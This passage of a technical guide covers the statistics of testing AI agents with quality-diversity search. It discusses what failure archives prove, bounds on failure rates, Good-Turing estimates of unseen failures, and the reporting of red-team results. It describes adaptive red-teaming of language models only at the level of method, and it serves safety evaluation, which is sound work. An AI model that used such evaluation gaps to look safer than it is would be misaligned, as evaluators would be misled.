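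Researchers have since disagreed about whether to improve the regret estimates or replace them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead because of the weak correlations that Rutherford and colleagues found. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) agree that existing estimates miss challenging levels but propose a better estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage. They also give the program that builds levels more frequent feedback, because it otherwise has difficulty learning which of its choices made a level hard. They report that the combination consistently outperforms existing methods, especially in large environments.

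*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compares PAIRED, prioritised replay, ACCEL and Sampling For Learnability with random training on four-legged robots. Its title raises the possibility that the gains come mainly from starting on easy levels. A simple test is to train one agent, without any search, on random levels that start easy and get harder on a fixed schedule.

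## Decide what the archive says about safety

Once the repairs are finished, someone has to decide whether the agent is safe enough to release. People may cite an archive for four claims: that certain failures exist, that the agent does worse in some regions than in others, that failures of some kind are absent, and that the agent fails rarely enough. An archive is strong evidence for the first claim and much weaker evidence for the other three.

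### What a failing cell shows

A failure that the tester has replayed and checked shows that the agent can fail in that way, however the search found it. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that passing tests can't settle whether an agent can fail, because an agent with a rare fault also passes nearly all of them. The elite also gives a lower bound on the worst failure in its cell. If one road takes the car 2.6 metres from the lane centre, the worst road in that cell takes it at least that far.

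Comparing cells is harder because the search doesn't try the same number of roads in each. Suppose the car fails on 1 per cent of roads in each of two cells. If the search tries 500 independent roads in one and 5 in the other, it has a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure in the first and a 5 per cent chance in the second. The map will probably show one cell as dangerous and the other as safe, although the car fails equally often in both. As with DeepHyperion's high-risk cells, the tester should draw the same number of new random roads in each cell before calling one worse.

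### Cells without a failure

If a cell holds no failure, the agent may be safe there, but it is also possible that the search tried few scenarios there, that no scenario can fill the cell, or that the test is broken.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, give examples of a search that was too small and a test that was broken. They used MAP-Elites to test models that score each step of reasoning. They counted an edit as a failure if it made a correct solution to a maths problem wrong but raised its score. Their grid had 25 cells, covering five kinds of edit at five sizes. When they used the lowest step score as the score of the whole solution, a search on 67 solutions found no failures. A larger run found one, and a search on harder problems found 19. In a test of another model, every score was zero because their program couldn't read the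 model's output. They excluded that run, but a tester who saw only the archive might have thought the model was perfectly robust.

Shihab and Afrin distinguish cells the search has visited, cells where it found a failure, and cells with a valid upper limit on how severe any failure can be. Only an upper limit supports a claim that failures are absent, and the share of cells with such a limit doesn't restrict how severe failures can be in the rest. They illustrated this on an artificial grid of 576 cells with a known worst severity in each, scaled so that the highest was 1. They assumed that every cell the search reached was then repaired almost perfectly.

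| Runs | Cells reached and repaired | Worst severity left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

After 96 per cent of the cells were repaired, the worst remaining failure was still 62 per cent as severe as the original worst. The paper also proves that the share of cells repaired cannot, on its own, give a general limit on how severe the worst remaining failure is, because that failure may be in an unrepaired cell.

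A limit on the worst failure requires knowing how fast the failure score can change. If no tested scenario scores above ε, the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every possible scenario lies within a distance r of a tested one, then

worst possible score ≤ ε + L × r

Suppose the car never strayed more than 1.2 metres from the lane centre on the tested roads, and every other road has a bend radius within 10 metres of a tested one. If each metre of difference in radius changes the car's maximum deviation by at most 0.05 metres, the car strays at most 1.7 metres on any road, which is inside the limit of 2.0. But the distance between roads has to include everything that affects the drive, not just the descriptors. With ten road parameters, testing every combination of five values each would take almost 10 million runs. A steering network may also react abruptly to a small change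 in the road, in which case L, the bound on how much the deviation changes per unit of distance, is too large to be useful.

On a small grid, MAP-Elites may not be the best way to fill the cells. With 45 runs per solution, Shihab and Afrin found failures in 10 of the 25 cells with MAP-Elites, and in 12 with either random edits or a systematic pass through the grid. A systematic pass also makes it easier for a tester to defend a claim that she looked everywhere.

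A search that finds nothing can count as evidence of safety if the tester knows how good it is at finding faults. Kaur counts an adaptive search as one trial, however many runs it contains, because each run depends on earlier ones. Suppose a search finds a failure in 90 per cent of unsafe cars and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely from an acceptable car as from an unsafe one. If the search instead finds a failure in 85 per cent of acceptable cars, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely. The tester can estimate the rate for unsafe cars by planting known faults in copies of the agent and repeating the search on each, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. To estimate the rate for acceptable cars, she needs agents she already considers acceptable.

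### From cells to a failure rate

The share of failing cells is not a failure rate, because the search chose the scenarios. Suppose cell A covers 99.9 per cent of real driving, and the car fails there 0.01 per cent of the time. Cell B covers the other 0.1 per cent, perhaps icy bends, and the car fails there 90 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.001

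or about 0.1 per cent, and cell B accounts for nine tenths of it. A thorough search would find a failure in both cells, so failure coverage would be 100 per cent.

The share of search runs that fail doesn't give the failure rate in operation either. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses that share to judge how well a search finds failures, but it estimates the probability of failure in operation separately. *CART* (2026), which presents an adaptive red-teaming method for language models, states that its results "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment".

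To calculate the overall failure rate, the tester needs each cell's share of real use and a random sample of scenarios within each cell. The elites can't serve as that sample because they are the worst cases the search could find. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) weights test results using a model of how often each class of situation occurs. Cell B, the rare one, needs few runs because its share of use limits how much it can add to the total. If 3,000 random runs in cell A produce no failure, A adds at most about 0.1 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. B can't add more than 0.1 points even if the car always fails there, so the overall rate is at most about 0.2 per cent.

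An error in a cell's share of driving can matter more than an error in its failure rate. If cell B really covers 1 per cent of driving instead of 0.1 per cent, the overall failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) warns that nobody can perfectly describe the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as a self-driving car.

The tester does not need cells and weights if she can draw scenarios directly from real use. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, 3,000 independent runs would all pass only about 5 per cent of the time. So if all 3,000 pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. In general, the bound after n runs with no failures is about 3/n, a rule that Kaur credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). A single failure among the 3,000 runs raises the bound to about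 0.16 per cent. At a minute per drive, 3,000 runs take about two days on one machine, but a bound of one in 100,000 requires 300,000 runs with no failures, which take about 208 days.

These runs must be independent. If the 3,000 runs are 300 roads with ten slight variations each, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 1,580 independent runs. The runs must also come from the conditions the claim covers, since 3,000 clean drives on dry roads do not bound the failure rate in snow.

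### Failures nobody has seen yet

A tester may also want to know how likely the next run is to show a new kind of failure. Suppose she runs 5,000 independent random scenarios, sorts the failures by kind, and finds that 12 kinds occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance is then 12/5,000, or 0.24 per cent. The estimate treats each run as if it had come last. The 12 runs that produced these one-time failures would then have shown a new kind, and the other 4,988 would not.

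The estimate comes with a weak guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a result that holds for any distribution: with probability 1 − γ, the error after N independent samples is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For 5,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 7 percentage points, far more than the estimate. The overall failure rate may give a tighter limit, because it includes new kinds of failure. If 60 of the 5,000 runs failed, the chance of a new kind of failure is at most about 1.5 per cent.

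In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the method to software testing, borrowing from ecologists who estimate how many species a survey has missed. In his example, a fuzzer (a program that feeds altered inputs to other software) had tried 63.6 million inputs on an image library in 12 hours without a crash. It had seen 447 execution paths exactly once, so about 7 in a million further inputs would take a new path. Since an undiscovered crash would show up as a new path, the probability that the next input causes one is at most about the same. Twelve hours later, the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. Böhme notes that such figures apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate.

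A quality-diversity archive is unsuitable for this calculation because it stores one elite per cell. If each cell counts as a kind, every kind has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is always 100 per cent. Counting all the runs of the search instead makes the estimate too low, because MAP-Elites soon produces near-copies of a rare failure. That kind then no longer counts as seen once, and the estimate falls even though the tester has learned nothing about other failures.

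Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, examined fuzzers that use earlier results to guide the search. They found that the usual estimators substantially understate the residual risk, and that reaching an acceptable level may take orders of magnitude more testing than the estimates suggest. This happens, they argue, because the chance of finding a particular error increases during such a search, and they propose new estimators that account for the increase.

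Good-Turing can also overstate the risk when one run reveals many new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test enters a long, unexplored part of a program. Only one test has reached each of 1,021 parts of the program, so the estimate is 1,021 divided by 100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the tests that reached at least one such part, here 3 of 100, and estimate 3 per cent. On real software, the median error of this method was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester could use it for long conversations in which an agent fails in several ways. The theory assumes independent tests, but the method also reduced the error on guided fuzzers.

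*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses when to stop testing. A tester who checks an ordinary estimate after every run and stops at the first low value will often stop too early. The paper's upper bound on the chance of an unseen kind of failure remains valid whenever the tester stops. It took an average of 3,045 recorded coding-agent sessions to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that this chance was below 10 per cent. That is a modest result, since at most about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure. An automated judge cut the number of sessions that needed a reliable failure label to 896, but raised the total to 8,943.

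The method allows the tester to choose scenarios adaptively if she knows how much more or less likely each one is in the test than in real use. If icy roads make up 1 per cent of driving and 20 per cent of the tests, a new failure on ice counts as a twentieth of a failure. The weights must also have an upper limit, which she can guarantee by drawing a fixed share of the tests from real use. MAP-Elites rarely meets these conditions, because the chance of generating a particular road depends on everything in the archive, and how often that road occurs in real use is usually unknown. Keeping the search and the random sample separate is simpler.

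### Archives in a safety argument

An archive is best suited to the search for unknown hazards. ISO 21448, a standard for driving systems, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but can't see a pedestrian against low sun. It groups scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, the standard aims to minimise the set of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous. A quality-diversity search can help because it tries combinations nobody thought to list.

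Finding such scenarios doesn't show that the remaining risk is low. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the size of each group represents the number of scenarios, not their risk, and that the standard requires statistical testing to show a low risk from unknown ones. Fifty new hazards in an archive may barely change the risk if none of them occurs on real roads. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises how the standard specifies acceptable levels of remaining risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) says the developer must monitor the system after release, which can include checking whether the earlier risk estimate was accurate.

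An archive can also help compare two versions of an agent, but, as in the Gemma study, the old version's failures are a poor test of the new one. Suppose each version fails in 1 per cent of scenarios, with no overlap. They are equally safe, but the old version fails on everything in its own archive of failures and the new version fails on none of it. The tester should search both versions with the same budget and run each on the other's archive. This shows her where the versions differ, but she still needs a random sample of scenarios to find out which fails less often.

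A reviewer who wants to challenge a safety claim needs less evidence. If a developer claims that the car handles every bend wider than 40 metres, one confirmed failure on a 50-metre bend refutes the claim. The same failure doesn't refute a claim that the car fails on fewer than one drive in 1,000, but it gives the reviewer a reason to ask how common such bends are and to request random tests on them.

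Public reports on AI models often lack the figures needed to check such claims. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and tests, and none with information on how far the tests depended on each other. For example, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful response from Claude 2. It sampled five responses per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so a reader can't calculate the rate per response.

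Kaur's review concerns how developers report results, so it doesn't establish whether any system card or safety case relies on a quality-diversity archive. The use of Rainbow Teaming on Llama 3 doesn't show that one does, because a developer can use a search to find faults without basing a safety claim on it. A developer who does cite an archive should publish the number of candidates tried in each cell and the share of failures that people confirmed.
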